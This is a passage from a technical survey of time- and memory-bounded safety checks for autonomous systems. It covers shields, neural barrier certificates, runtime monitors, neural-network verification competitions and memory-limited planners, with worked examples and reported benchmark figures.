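where *δ* is a number between 0 and 1. If the safest action has a 2% risk and *δ* is 0.5, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 4%. If *δ* is 1, it allows only the safest. The shield never blocks every action, so the agent cannot get stuck, but when every action is dangerous it still allows one. A designer can set a fixed maximum risk instead, but the shield must still allow the safest action if all of them exceed the maximum.

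The shield computes between decisions. A robot in a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the next junction, so the shield assesses the choices there while the robot travels. It has to account for every position that other agents might have reached by then, and it can update the result when one of them makes a choice. This online shield has no guaranteed upper limit on its computing time, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend it only where the agent can wait for a late result.

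They tested it on a two-player version of the video game Snake, in which each player steers a growing line around a map and loses by running into a snake. Computing time grew exponentially with the horizon. Up to 17 steps, every computation took less than a second. At 20 steps the slowest took about 3 seconds, and close to 30 steps the slowest took minutes. The time roughly triples every three steps, so a computer ten times as fast would extend the horizon by only about six steps.

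Fifteen steps were enough to make a large difference. A simple learning agent won 96 of 100 games with the shield and 54 without it. The team first published experiments with this agent in 2020. A game in which each move takes about a second is an easy setting for a shield.

Agents that trained with a shield came to depend on it. In a later experiment, a neural network trained without a shield won 870 of 1,000 games without one. A network trained with a shield won 906 games with the shield in place, but only 698 when it was removed, because the shield had prevented the collisions the agent would have learned from. Penalising the agent for each blocked action raised the unshielded score to at most 776. A gate that lets actions through when it runs out of time would expose this weakness, which is another reason to fail closed.

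The guarantee is weaker than a full proof because it gives a probability, which is only as accurate as the model of how others behave, and because it covers only the time up to the horizon. The shield doesn't require a safe end state, so it may let the agent reach a position where every remaining action is dangerous. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring decision points, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

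### Preparing a shield for every state

An offline shield does all this work before the system starts. It analyses every action in every state and stores the results, so the gate only has to look them up at run time. If the model contains no chance events, the shield can identify every action that keeps the system safe forever.

The difficulty is the number of states. Suppose a robot and a person share a warehouse floor of 100 by 100 cells. Each can be in any of 10,000 cells, so there are 100 million combinations of positions. A table that stores a one-byte result for each of five actions in every combination takes 500 megabytes. Adding a second person multiplies this by 10,000, to 5 terabytes.

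Könighofer and colleagues cite an offline shield, for a setting comparable to the Snake game, that took about six hours to compute with a horizon of only 10 steps. The computation treated the four opponents one at a time, and the results were combined during the game. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020), the first version of their work, also mentions that looking up results in a huge database can cause significant delays.

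An offline shield therefore suits a small, unchanging environment with short deadlines, while an online shield suits a large or changing one in which the agent can wait between decisions.

Later designs do some of the work in advance and some at run time. One, verification-guided shielding, uses verification in advance to identify the regions where the system needs a shield. Another, from 2025, adjusts a verified set of safe actions as the system learns more about its surroundings, but it requires a verified fallback and an expert's model of the system.

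### Checking a neural certificate near the current state

A barrier function certifies that a system will stay safe forever. It assigns a number to every state. The number is zero or more in every starting state and negative in every unsafe one, and the system's motion can never take it from zero or above to below zero. If these conditions hold everywhere, the system can never reach an unsafe state.

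Engineers can train a neural network to act as the barrier function, but they then have to verify that it meets the conditions. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, attempted full verification for a satellite approaching another in orbit. Verification took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. For a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, it had not finished after two hours.

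They argue that most of this work is unnecessary because the satellite will visit only a tiny fraction of its possible states. Its state consists of six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. A grid with 100 points in each dimension has a trillion points, while a single path might pass through about 100 of them.

The gate checks the certificate only in the region that the satellite could reach within the horizon. Computing this region requires the limits on the satellite's thrust but no other information about the controller. If the region contains no unsafe state, the gate lets the controller continue. Otherwise, the gate searches for the boundary where the barrier function is zero and checks the conditions there. The network divides the state space into pieces and is linear within each one, so the gate can check a piece quickly and move on to its neighbours. If a check fails,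 the fallback takes over.

The timing determines how far the gate has to look. Suppose it observes the system every *ε* seconds and the fallback needs *h* seconds. A check may take up to *ε* seconds to finish. Its verdict has to hold for another *ε* seconds until the next one arrives, and then leave *h* seconds for the fallback. Each check must therefore cover

2*ε* + *h*

seconds and finish within *ε*. With decisions every 0.1 seconds and a fallback that takes 3 seconds, it must cover 3.2 seconds. A slower check needs a longer horizon, which makes it slower still.

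On the satellite, the average check took less than 16 milliseconds for horizons of up to 20 seconds, well within the 100-millisecond control interval. But the soundness theorem requires every check to finish on time, and a low average doesn't guarantee that. Checks take longest near the boundary of the certified region, where the gate may have to examine many pieces and has the least time to spare.

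The gate found more faults with a longer horizon. Full verification had already shown that one sixteen-layer network's certificate was invalid. With a horizon of 4 seconds, the gate found a violation in 5 of 323 runs, and with 20 seconds it found violations in 181 of them. The other runs didn't come near enough to a faulty region, so a successful local check establishes little about the rest of the certificate. A full proof would show that the satellite is safe from every permitted starting state, while the local check covers only the next few seconds of one flight. The gate still needs a fallback that works if the certificate fails.

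### Watching for a certificate that no longer fits

All these checks rely on a model of how the system moves. If a robot's motor wears out or its load changes, the model may no longer match the robot, and the proof may no longer apply. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses statistics to detect this mismatch from the robot's actual movements.

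The certificate for systems with random disturbances uses a barrier function *B*, where higher values mean more danger. *B* is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average doesn't increase from one step to the next. Under these conditions, the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most the starting value of *B*. For example, a robot that starts in a state where *B* is 0.04 has at most a 4% chance of ever becoming unsafe.

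The monitor tests whether *B* really doesn't increase on average. It works like a gambler who bets that *B* will rise. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and after each step the monitor multiplies the total by

1 + *λ* × (change in *B*),

where *λ* is the size of the bet, chosen before the step. If the certificate is valid, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit. The probability that the total ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so an alarm at 20 has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per run, however long the run lasts.

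With the largest permitted bet at every step, the total is the current value of *B* divided by its starting value. If a robot starts with *B* at 0.04, the alarm goes off when *B* reaches 0.8, but if it starts at 0.1, *B* would have to reach 2, which may be too late. Cao and colleagues therefore vary the bet according to recent changes in *B*. The monitor stops betting while *B* is falling, so it keeps its earlier winnings and can bet them when *B* rises again.

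They tested this on a robot arm controlled by a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They introduced faults such as rotated commands and a steady push on the hand, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left its permitted workspace. Without the monitor, 83 of 180 runs were unsafe, compared with 19 when an alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints. The monitor took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step.

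These results came from a setting that made early alarms more likely by raising the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% per run. Even so, no fault-free run set off an alarm. With the standard 10% limit, 40 of the 180 runs became unsafe.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed dangers. A full proof, or even a sound check over a short horizon, rules out every violation within its scope if its assumptions hold. This monitor instead collects evidence that the assumptions are wrong, which takes time. In some runs, the arm left its workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

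## Accepting looser bounds on neural networks

The satellite's gate saved time by checking its certificate only in a small region. A verifier can also save time by computing looser bounds, and for many neural networks this is the only practical choice. Finding the exact range of a network's outputs can take days. Finding bounds that are guaranteed to contain that range is much faster, but if they are too wide, the verifier has to abstain.

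### Why exact verification is slow

A neural network passes numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the result. This function is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron is therefore either on, passing its result along, or off, outputting zero.

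If the same neurons were on for every input, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and linear programming, a standard method, could quickly determine whether any input breaks the property. But different inputs switch on different neurons, and *n* neurons have up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> on-off patterns. Even the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that researchers use as a standard test, with 300 neurons each, have up to about 10<sup>90</sup> patterns.

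Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. Given an input that breaks the property, a violation is quick to check by running the network on it. Finding such an input can be as hard as any other NP-complete problem, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a set of test networks built on this principle in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

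The clause "A or B or not C" is false only if A and B are false (0) and C is true (1). A neuron that computes ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. With one such neuron for each clause, the outputs add up to zero exactly when every clause is true. The inputs might also be fractions, so two more neurons for each variable compute ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1), which is zero if A is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input that makes both totals zero solves the puzzle of making every clause true. A verifier that was fast and exact for every network would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which no known method does.

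### Intervals, lines and cases

Suppose a tiny network limits a robot's speed. Its input *x* is the requested speed, between −10 and 10, and its two neurons compute

*a* = ReLU(*x*) and *b* = ReLU(*x* − 5).

The output, *a* − *b*, is 0 for negative requests, equals the request between 0 and 5, and stays at 5 for higher requests. The gate has to prove that the output never exceeds 6.

Interval bound propagation computes a range for each neuron from the ranges in the layer before. Here *a* lies between 0 and 10. Since *x* − 5 lies between −15 and 5, *b* lies between 0 and 5. The output is therefore at most 10 − 0 = 10, which isn't enough to prove the property. This bound is sound but loose, because it combines the largest *a* with the smallest *b*, which never occur together. The method takes only about twice as long as running the network.

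Linear bound propagation also keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, one that is never below it and one that is never above it. For requests between −10 and 10,

*a* ≤ (*x* + 10)/2 and *b* ≥ (*x* − 5)/2.

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels *x* and leaves a limit of 7.5, which is tighter but still above 6. The limit depends on the slope the verifier chooses for the lower line. A slope of 0 gives 10, and a slope of 1 gives 15. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts such slopes automatically to tighten its bounds.

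No slope gives a limit below 7.5 here, but the gate can prove the property by checking separately the cases where *b* is off and where it is on. If *x* is at most 5, *b* is off and *a* is at most 5, so the output is at most 5. If *x* is at least 5, both neurons are on, and the output is *x* − (*x* − 5) = 5.

| Method | Proven limit on the output | Verdict for a limit of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 10 | unknown |
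| Straight lines | 7.5 | unknown |
| Two cases for *b* | 5 | safe |

The same method works on more than a single network. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to combine a controller, a model of the machine and a safety certificate into one function, and then bound that function. For example, checking a barrier function's conditions becomes checking whether one number stays positive throughout a region.

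Enclosing shapes other than pairs of lines can give tighter bounds but take more computation. In *(DNN)²*, Rosen (2026) describes a formulation that gives the exact answer but is NP-hard to solve. A slightly looser version is tractable in theory but too large for standard solvers at practical sizes. Rosen's faster method for solving this version often matched the exact answer in experiments.

### Turning time into tighter bounds

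Branch and bound automates case splitting. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole problem. If the bound is inconclusive, it splits the problem in two, either by fixing a neuron as on in one part and off in the other or by halving the range of an input, and bounds each part. It discards the parts it has proved safe and splits the rest again. The search ends when no parts remain, when the verifier finds an input that breaks the property, or when time runs out.

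This makes branch and bound an anytime algorithm. The loosest bound among the parts is always valid for the whole problem, so a verifier that runs out of time still has a sound bound. If the robot's output only had to stay below 8, the gate could stop at the bound of 7.5 without splitting the problem.

The gains can slow down quickly, because each round of splitting doubles the number of parts if the verifier can't discard any. According to Li and colleagues, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once. In the worst case, splitting reaches that limit after about fifteen rounds.

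In practice, splitting makes a large difference. The 2026 verification competition included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, that searches for violations and then applies linear bounds without any splitting. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of splitting, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and handled fewer kinds of network. Still, the results suggest that more than a quarter of the properties α,β-CROWN proved need no splitting, and a gate with little time could prioritize those.

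A gate can also try the methods in sequence, starting with those that need the least computation. NNV, another competitor, first runs the network on sample inputs to look for a violation. If it finds none, it computes a loose bound, then a tighter one, and finally attempts an exact analysis until the time limit. Easy cases finish early, so the limit affects only the hard ones.

Some cases remain hard even with a long time limit. Ladner and colleagues report a test on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, meaning that small changes to an image's pixels cannot change the classification. The verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks and ran out of time on 2,994, or 5%.

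Because of those timeouts, it is unclear which of two classifiers is right and robust on more of the test images. The verifier proved this for 66.0% of the images with one classifier and 60.3% with a wider version, but it timed out on 6.6% and 14.3%, respectively. If the classifiers were right and robust on all of those images too, their scores would be 72.6% and 74.6%, and the wider one would be ahead.

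### The yearly verification competition

Every problem in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has a time limit. In the 2025 edition, whoever proposed a set of problems chose the limit for each one, up to a total of six hours for the set, so a set could contain six one-hour problems or a hundred of 3.6 minutes each. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list limits of 116 seconds for the collision-avoidance networks, some of which had originally taken days to verify, and 20 seconds for a small text classifier.

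A correct proof or a genuine violation earned 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. A tool that guesses therefore gains points on average only if it is right more than fifteen times out of sixteen. A safety gate should be much stricter, since a single false "safe" verdict can cause an accident.

α,β-CROWN won in both years. In 2025 it settled 2,575 problems in the regular track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 violations. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of 3,373, or 94%. The 2026 track had 24 sets of problems instead of 16, so the higher total isn't a measure of progress.

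The 94% is also weak evidence of how often a gate would get an answer in time. The competition's problems are not a random sample of what a deployed system meets, and some proposers removed those that a basic method could already solve. Each team could tune its tool to those problem sets. Most of the tools, including the winner, ran on a rented server with 128 GB of memory and a graphics processor with another 24 GB, far more than most vehicles carry.

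Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using an AI coding agent, came second in 2026. It settled 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers. One established verifier gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as wrong, and a new one gave 955, partly because of a late bug in how it reported violations. The organisers want to eventually require a certificate with every "safe" verdict.

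Most of the tools take longer to start than many control loops allow for a whole decision. The organisers measured each tool's overhead as its shortest time on any problem, including trivial ones. This overhead ranged from 0.9 to 14.2 seconds in 2025 and from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds in 2026. α,β-CROWN needed 6.0 seconds in 2025 and 5.6 in 2026. The wheeled robot and the racing car described earlier decide every 50 milliseconds, so even the fastest tool would miss 18 decisions before it began useful work. A vehicle moving at 15 m/s would travel 84 metres in the 5.6 seconds α,β-CROWN takes to start.

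Much of this delay is avoidable, because the competition restarts each tool for every problem, whereas a gate could load its verifier once and keep it in memory. The organisers are considering running problems in batches, which would give a better idea of how long each check takes once the tool is running. Until then, the published totals are more useful for choosing a method than for setting a deadline in milliseconds.

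### Networks inside control loops

The competition checks a network on its own, but a controller's output changes the machine's state, which becomes the controller's next input. Any looseness in one step's bounds widens the range of inputs for the next step. After many steps, the computed range of states can be far wider than the range the machine would actually reach.

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, tests verifiers on such loops. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 problems on the same hardware. In one problem, a neural network controls the speed of a car following another that suddenly slows down, and it updates the control every 0.1 seconds. The tools had to prove that the gap stays safe for five seconds across a range of starting positions and speeds.

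| Tool | Cruise control, 5 s | Quadrotor, 5 s | Navigation, ordinary training | Navigation, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 3.2 s | 33 s | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.9 s | 3,466 s | 135 s | 22.5 s |
| JuliaReach | 0.5 s | unknown after 9.5 s | not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax | 0.12 s | no result | no result | 32.6 s |

All four tools proved the cruise-control property, but none finished within one control period. The fastest, immrax, solved a slightly different problem because it assumed the network adjusts the car continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds. On a pendulum problem, the same assumption reversed the verdict. A half-second proof could still be useful if the gate subtracts the computing time from the horizon, as the group of quadcopters did.

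A gate that checks only the region around its current state has an easier task than these tools, which had to cover a fairly large starting region. On the quadrotor problem, JuliaReach couldn't prove the property for the full region, but it did so in about 10 seconds when the region was a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions. CROWN-Reach proved it for the full region by dividing the region into 1,024 pieces, which took almost an hour.

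Frequent decisions make the problem harder. In another task, a controller balances a pole on a cart and acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run has 500 decisions. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools failed because the controller acts so often. CORA succeeded in 227 seconds, but only after its developers reduced the starting region to 40% of its original width in each dimension.

The easiest way to speed up verification may be to change the network. The navigation problem has two controllers of the same size for a robot that must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. One had ordinary training, while the other was trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points, which made it less sensitive to small changes. CORA verified the second controller about 180 times faster than the first, a larger speedup than a designer could count on from a faster computer.

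Training for robustness can make a network worse at its task. Two of the image classifiers from the timeout test have the same design. The one trained to tolerate small pixel changes classified 84% of images correctly, and the verifier timed out on 6.6% of its checks. The one trained to tolerate changes four times as large caused timeouts on only 1.3% of checks but classified just 57% of images correctly. Designers should therefore measure a controller's performance again after robust training.

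The controllers in ARCH-COMP have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The largest image network in VNN-COMP has 138 million parameters, but the tools only have to analyse one pass through it, often with changes to just a few pixels.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

All these methods use the network's structure but no knowledge of how it solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such knowledge could make proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They wanted to prove a lower limit on each network's accuracy over all possible inputs.

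There are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 17 million, inputs, so a network's accuracy can be proved exactly by running it on every one. The accuracy averaged 99.92%. To find a proof that takes less computation, Gross and colleagues studied how the networks work. A network gives more weight to larger numbers in the list and copies the number with the most weight to its output.

They then proved that the network is right about a list if it is right about certain simpler lists, each with at most three different numbers. This reduces the number of cases from roughly 64<sup>4</sup> to 64<sup>3</sup>. Even shorter proofs group many cases together and assume the worst about each group. The table gives the average results, with times for a computer that does a billion operations per second.

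| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Time | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2<sup>47</sup> | 39 hours | 99.9% |
| Check the simpler lists | 2<sup>25</sup> | 0.03 s | 95.3% |
| Group the cases | 2<sup>21</sup> | 0.002 s | 70.2% |
| Group the cases, without averaging | 2<sup>21</sup> | 0.002 s | 34.9% |

Proofs that required less computation gave looser bounds, but the loss in proven accuracy relative to the computation saved varied enormously. Checking only the simpler lists reduced computation by a factor of four million and lowered the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. Grouping the cases reduced computation by only another factor of sixteen and lowered the proven accuracy by a further 25 points.

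Understanding the network better can also tighten a bound without adding computation, as the last two rows show. A proof that bounds two parts of a network separately may combine worst cases that never occur together, as the intervals did in the speed limiter. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by moving the average effect of one part into the other before bounding them, which doubled the proven accuracy with about the same number of operations.

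The main obstacle is the part of the network that nobody can explain. Each simplification leaves a small error that looks like noise. These errors mostly cancel or stay small, but a proof must allow for the worst way they could combine. If each of ten layers could double an error, the proof would have to allow for an error about a thousand times as large. Even in these one-layer networks, one worst-case bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless.

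Another obstacle was that people had to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general recipe that could replace this work. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe the activity in many layers of the first as a combination of a few shared features. The proof follows these features from layer to layer and keeps a running limit on how far the description may be from the real activity:

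new error ≤ *K* × old error + error added by this layer,

where *K* is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference.

Some of the added error comes from features that affect the same neuron at once. The researchers penalised such overlaps while training crosscoders for a language model with 33 million parameters. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer, a penalised crosscoder retained 63% of the performance recovered by its full set of features, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. Such simpler descriptions should make the error easier to bound.

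So far the recipe gives useful bounds only within single layers of one type. Across the whole model, the errors multiply until the final bound guarantees nothing. Larger models will need either better descriptions or a justification for assuming that errors don't all combine in the worst way. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour, which would no longer be sound.

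A compact proof of this kind bounds how often the network is wrong on average. Even a tight bound would not be enough for a gate, because a network with a proven accuracy of 95% may still be wrong about the decision at hand. Such a proof is more useful before deployment, for example when developers choose between two networks.

### Sampling instead of proving

Developers can also estimate an average by testing random inputs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of tests they need. To estimate a failure rate to within *ε*, with a probability of at most *δ* of missing by more, it is enough to run

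*n* = ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

independent tests. For a margin of 0.01 and 99.9% confidence, that is ln(2000)/0.0002, or about 38,000. The number is the same for a network with two neurons and one with a trillion. A larger network takes longer to run, but it doesn't need more tests. Halving the margin requires four times as many.

Sampling is often the only practical option for large networks, but a proof can take less computation for small ones. In the task with four numbers, running 38,000 tests takes about 1/440 as many operations as running every input, while the proof from simpler lists takes about 1/4,000,000 as many. The proof also required researchers to work out how the network operates, and the operation count doesn't include that work.

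A sample doesn't bound the worst case. If all 38,000 tests succeed, then at the same confidence level the network could still fail on one input in 5,500. At that rate, a controller that makes 20 decisions a second would fail about every four and a half minutes if its decisions were like independent random tests. They usually aren't, because one unusual situation can last for many decisions. The estimate also assumes that real inputs come from the same distribution as the tests, which won't be true if an attacker searches for inputs that cause failures.

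VNN-COMP has tested this difference. One tool, SobolBox, spreads test inputs evenly through the permitted range, searches near the most extreme outputs, and returns "safe" if it finds no violation. In 2025 the organisers counted 55 of its answers as wrong. When they also accepted violations that rounding errors of up to a millionth might have hidden, the count rose to 437. A later version gave two wrong answers in 2026 but settled only 559 problems. The competition also includes a set in which every network has a violation, and the set's designers hid some of these where standard searches have trouble finding them.

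Sampling is a good way to measure a gate's abstention rate, because an average is enough when the gate fails closed and its fallback works. A designer could estimate the rate to within one percentage point, for any time limit, by running the verifier on 38,000 situations recorded in normal use and spaced far enough apart to be nearly independent.

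## Limiting the memory a planner may use

A planner that searches for a route or a sequence of actions often runs out of memory before it runs out of time, because it stores every situation it has considered. Designers can make it use less memory, but the plans then take longer to find or come with weaker guarantees.

### Why memory runs out before time

A search planner starts with one state, which is a complete description of the situation, and a list of actions that turn one state into another. It picks a state, generates every state one action could lead to, adds these to its records, and repeats the process until it reaches a goal. It uses the records to recognise states it has already reached by another route and to trace the plan back from the goal to the start.

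*A Survey of Parallel A\** (Fukunaga, Botea and colleagues, 2017) reports that general-purpose planners generate 10,000 to 100,000 states per second. If each state takes 100 bytes, a planner working at the higher speed uses 10 megabytes per second. It fills 512 MB in about 51 seconds and 8 GB in about 13 minutes, and a faster processor would shorten these times. Specialised puzzle solvers can generate more than a million states per second, which would fill 8 GB in less than 90 seconds.

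In classical planning, the starting state is certain and every action has one predictable result. Even then, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem's description, however long the computation takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. Planning is this hard because a planning problem can simulate any program with limited memory. Each yes-or-no fact represents one bit of memory, each action represents an instruction, and a plan exists exactly when the program reaches a chosen state. Plans can also be very long. Moving 30 discs in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle takes 2<sup>30</sup> − 1 moves, more than a billion.

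In principle, a planner can work with very little memory. To check whether it can get from state A to state B in at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> steps, it can try every possible state as the midpoint and check the two halves one after the other, reusing the same memory. If each state is described by 30 yes-or-no facts, a plan that never repeats a state has fewer than 2<sup>30</sup> steps, so 30 levels of halving are enough. Storing one 30-bit midpoint at each level takes 900 bits, whereas storing every state at 100 bytes each would take about 100 GB. But the planner may have to try a billion midpoints at every level, which could require up to 2<sup>930</sup> checks. Practical methods fall between these extremes of memory and time.

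### Repeating work to save memory

The best-known search method, A*, estimates the total cost of a plan that passes through a state *s* as

*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*).

Here *g* is the cost of the best known route to *s*, and *h*, the heuristic, estimates the remaining cost from *s* to the goal. A* always continues from the state with the lowest *f*. It finds a plan of the lowest possible cost if *h* never overestimates, but it stores every state it generates.

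Iterative-deepening A* (IDA*) follows one path at a time and turns back when *f* exceeds a bound. If it finds no plan, it raises the bound slightly and starts again. It stores only the current path, so its memory use grows in proportion to plan length.

IDA* cannot detect that it has already reached a state by another route. A street grid of 10 by 10 blocks has only 121 junctions but 184,756 shortest routes between opposite corners, and IDA* may follow each route separately. It can also run forever if no plan exists. For example, a robot that can walk back and forth has infinitely many paths, so IDA* always has longer ones to try when it raises its bound.

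Restarting the search adds little work if each round is much larger than the one before. If every round is ten times as large as the previous one, all the earlier rounds together add only about 11% to the last one. The worst case is a problem in which each round adds a single new state. Expanding a state means generating its successors. If A* needs a million expansions on such a problem, IDA* needs about 500 billion.

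*Zooming Cautiously* (Orseau, Lelis and Lattimore, 2019) describes a method called Zoomer that avoids this. Zoomer caps the number of expansions and uses a binary search to find how high the cost bound can go without the search exceeding the cap. If it finds no plan, it doubles the cap. If the million states in the example have costs spaced evenly between 50 and 100, Zoomer is guaranteed to make at most 88 million expansions. Its memory use still grows only in proportion to the length of the path. The guarantee assumes that only one route leads to each state, which is not true of the street grid.

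A hybrid method starts with a search that uses a lot of memory and then switches to one that uses less. A\*+BFHS (Bu and Korf, 2022) runs A\* until it has used a tenth of the available memory. It then searches onward from the states A\* had not yet expanded, starting with those furthest from the start. This second search proceeds in layers, each one step beyond the last. It keeps only three layers at a time and discards any state whose *f* exceeds the current bound. When it reaches the goal, it runs a short additional search to recover the part of the plan it had discarded.

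Bu and Korf ran about 550 problems, and the first phase alone solved around 500. A* needed more than 8 GB of memory, the limit in the International Planning Competition, on 22 of the 32 hardest problems. The hybrid exceeded that limit on only one. The table compares A* and the hybrid on four of the 32, run on a computer with 236 GB of memory.

| Problem | States stored, A* | Time, A* | States stored, hybrid | Time, hybrid |
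|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking cars | 606 million | 29 min | 63 million | 45 min |
| Stacking blocks | 556 million | 26 min | 80 million | 39 min |
| Delivering parcels | 58 million | 4 min | 20 million | 13 min |
| Planning a hike | 368 million | 41 min | 148 million | 21 h |

The hybrid still guarantees a lowest-cost plan, but it works only if every action has the same cost. The extra time is hard to predict. The hybrid took about one and a half times as long as A* on the parking problem, but 31 times as long on the hiking problem because it kept regenerating the same states. A designer who saves memory this way therefore has to allow for a much longer worst-case time.

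### Discarding states

If any plan will do, a planner can use greedy best-first search, which ignores the cost so far and always continues from the state with the lowest *h*. It often finds a plan quickly, but the plan may be far longer than necessary. It also stores every state, so it too can run out of memory. Vernik, Tuisov and Shleyfman (2026), in *GONDOR to the Rescue*, add a way to continue when the memory is full:

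1. The planner searches greedily and marks each new state as an "outpost" with a probability of 1%. The starting state is always an outpost. Every state also has a pointer to the last outpost on the way to it.
2. When the records reach the memory limit, the planner deletes every state except the outposts and continues from those. If the limit is 10 million states, about 100,000 remain after the first clean-up.
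3. It repeats this each time the memory fills up, until it reaches the goal.
4. It then traces the plan back from the goal as far as the surviving records go, and follows the pointers from outpost to outpost back to the start.
5. It clears the rest of the memory, searches again for a path between each pair of neighbouring outposts on this route, and joins the pieces together.

A second version also saves memory on the list of states already seen. It replaces the list with a Bloom filter, an array of bits that all start at 0. The planner records a state by computing 23 positions from it and setting the bits there to 1. It treats a state as already seen if all 23 of its bits are 1. The filter takes about 4 bytes per state because it doesn't store the states themselves. However, other states may have set the same 23 bits. With 100 million states in the filter, the planner wrongly skips about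 one new state in ten million.

Vernik and colleagues tested the methods on 400 problems with a limit of ten minutes each. The language model GPT-5.1 wrote ten heuristics for each type of problem, and the table shows the number of problems solved with the best one for each type.

| Method | Solved with 8 GB | Solved with 512 MB |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 302 | 285 |
| Greedy search with Bloom filter | 302 | 290 |
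| GONDOR | 307 | 296 |
| GONDOR with Bloom filter | 308 | 298 |

The gains are small, but with 512 MB the Bloom-filter version of GONDOR solved only four fewer problems than greedy search did with sixteen times as much memory. Choosing the best heuristic after seeing the results makes every method look better than it would perform in use. Across all ten heuristics, the Bloom-filter version raised successful runs from 2,339 to 2,406 out of 4,000 with 8 GB, and from 2,000 to 2,196 with 512 MB.

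GONDOR also takes longer to fail. Greedy search often ran out of memory after 30 to 200 seconds with 8 GB, and after 10 to 40 seconds with 512 MB. GONDOR kept searching, and when it failed, it had usually used much more of the ten minutes allowed. An early failure leaves time to try another method, so a planner that discards states needs a strict time limit.

Vernik and colleagues prove that if the number of states is finite, GONDOR without the Bloom filter will, with probability 1, either find a plan or correctly report that none exists. But the proof limits only the number of new states between clean-ups. Outposts accumulate, and in the worst case every state becomes one. GONDOR can therefore fill a computer's memory with outposts and fail before it reaches either result.

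The Bloom filter weakens the guarantee further. If the only way to the goal passes through a state that the planner skips by mistake, the planner may run out of states to try and report that no plan exists when one does. This is very unlikely in a single search, but it means that a failed search no longer proves that no plan exists.

### "No plan" and "limit reached"

A plan may still exist when a planner runs out of memory. On six of Bu and Korf's problems, A* stopped without a plan because its table of states was full, at roughly 800 million entries. The hybrid found a plan for all six.

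Confusing running out of memory with proving that no plan exists can be dangerous. Suppose a delivery drone may fly over a school only if no other route exists, and its planner runs out of memory while searching for another route. If the software records this as "no route found" and the next component treats that as "no route exists", the drone flies over the school even though there may be another route.

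*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for language-model agents that distinguishes between the outcomes. The planner turns the agent's catalogue of tools into a planning problem, in which each tool needs some kinds of information and supplies others. A weather forecast, for instance, needs coordinates and a date. One tool can supply a city's coordinates, and another can turn "next Monday" into a date. The planner searches for the shortest series of tool calls that produces everything the user asked for.

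The search returns a plan if it finds one, NOPLAN if it expands every reachable state without finding one, and LIMIT if it expands 2,048 states before either happens. Eleven independent yes-or-no facts give 2,048 combinations, so a request that involves many tools could reach the limit.

NOPLAN is a proof that no series of calls allowed by the system's own checks can complete the request. A larger budget would not help, so the user needs a different tool or goal. After LIMIT, a longer search might succeed.

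The proof applies only to the tools as the catalogue describes them. If a tool returns coordinates but its entry doesn't list them, the planner may return NOPLAN for a request the tool could have helped with. Shrestha and colleagues did not measure how often searches end in NOPLAN rather than LIMIT, so it is unclear how useful the proof is in practice.

Separating the outcomes takes little extra programming. Zoomer's inner search also returns "budget exceeded" and "none" as different results. Zoomer could not work otherwise, because it raises the cost bound after "none" and lowers it after "budget exceeded".

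### Certificates for planning

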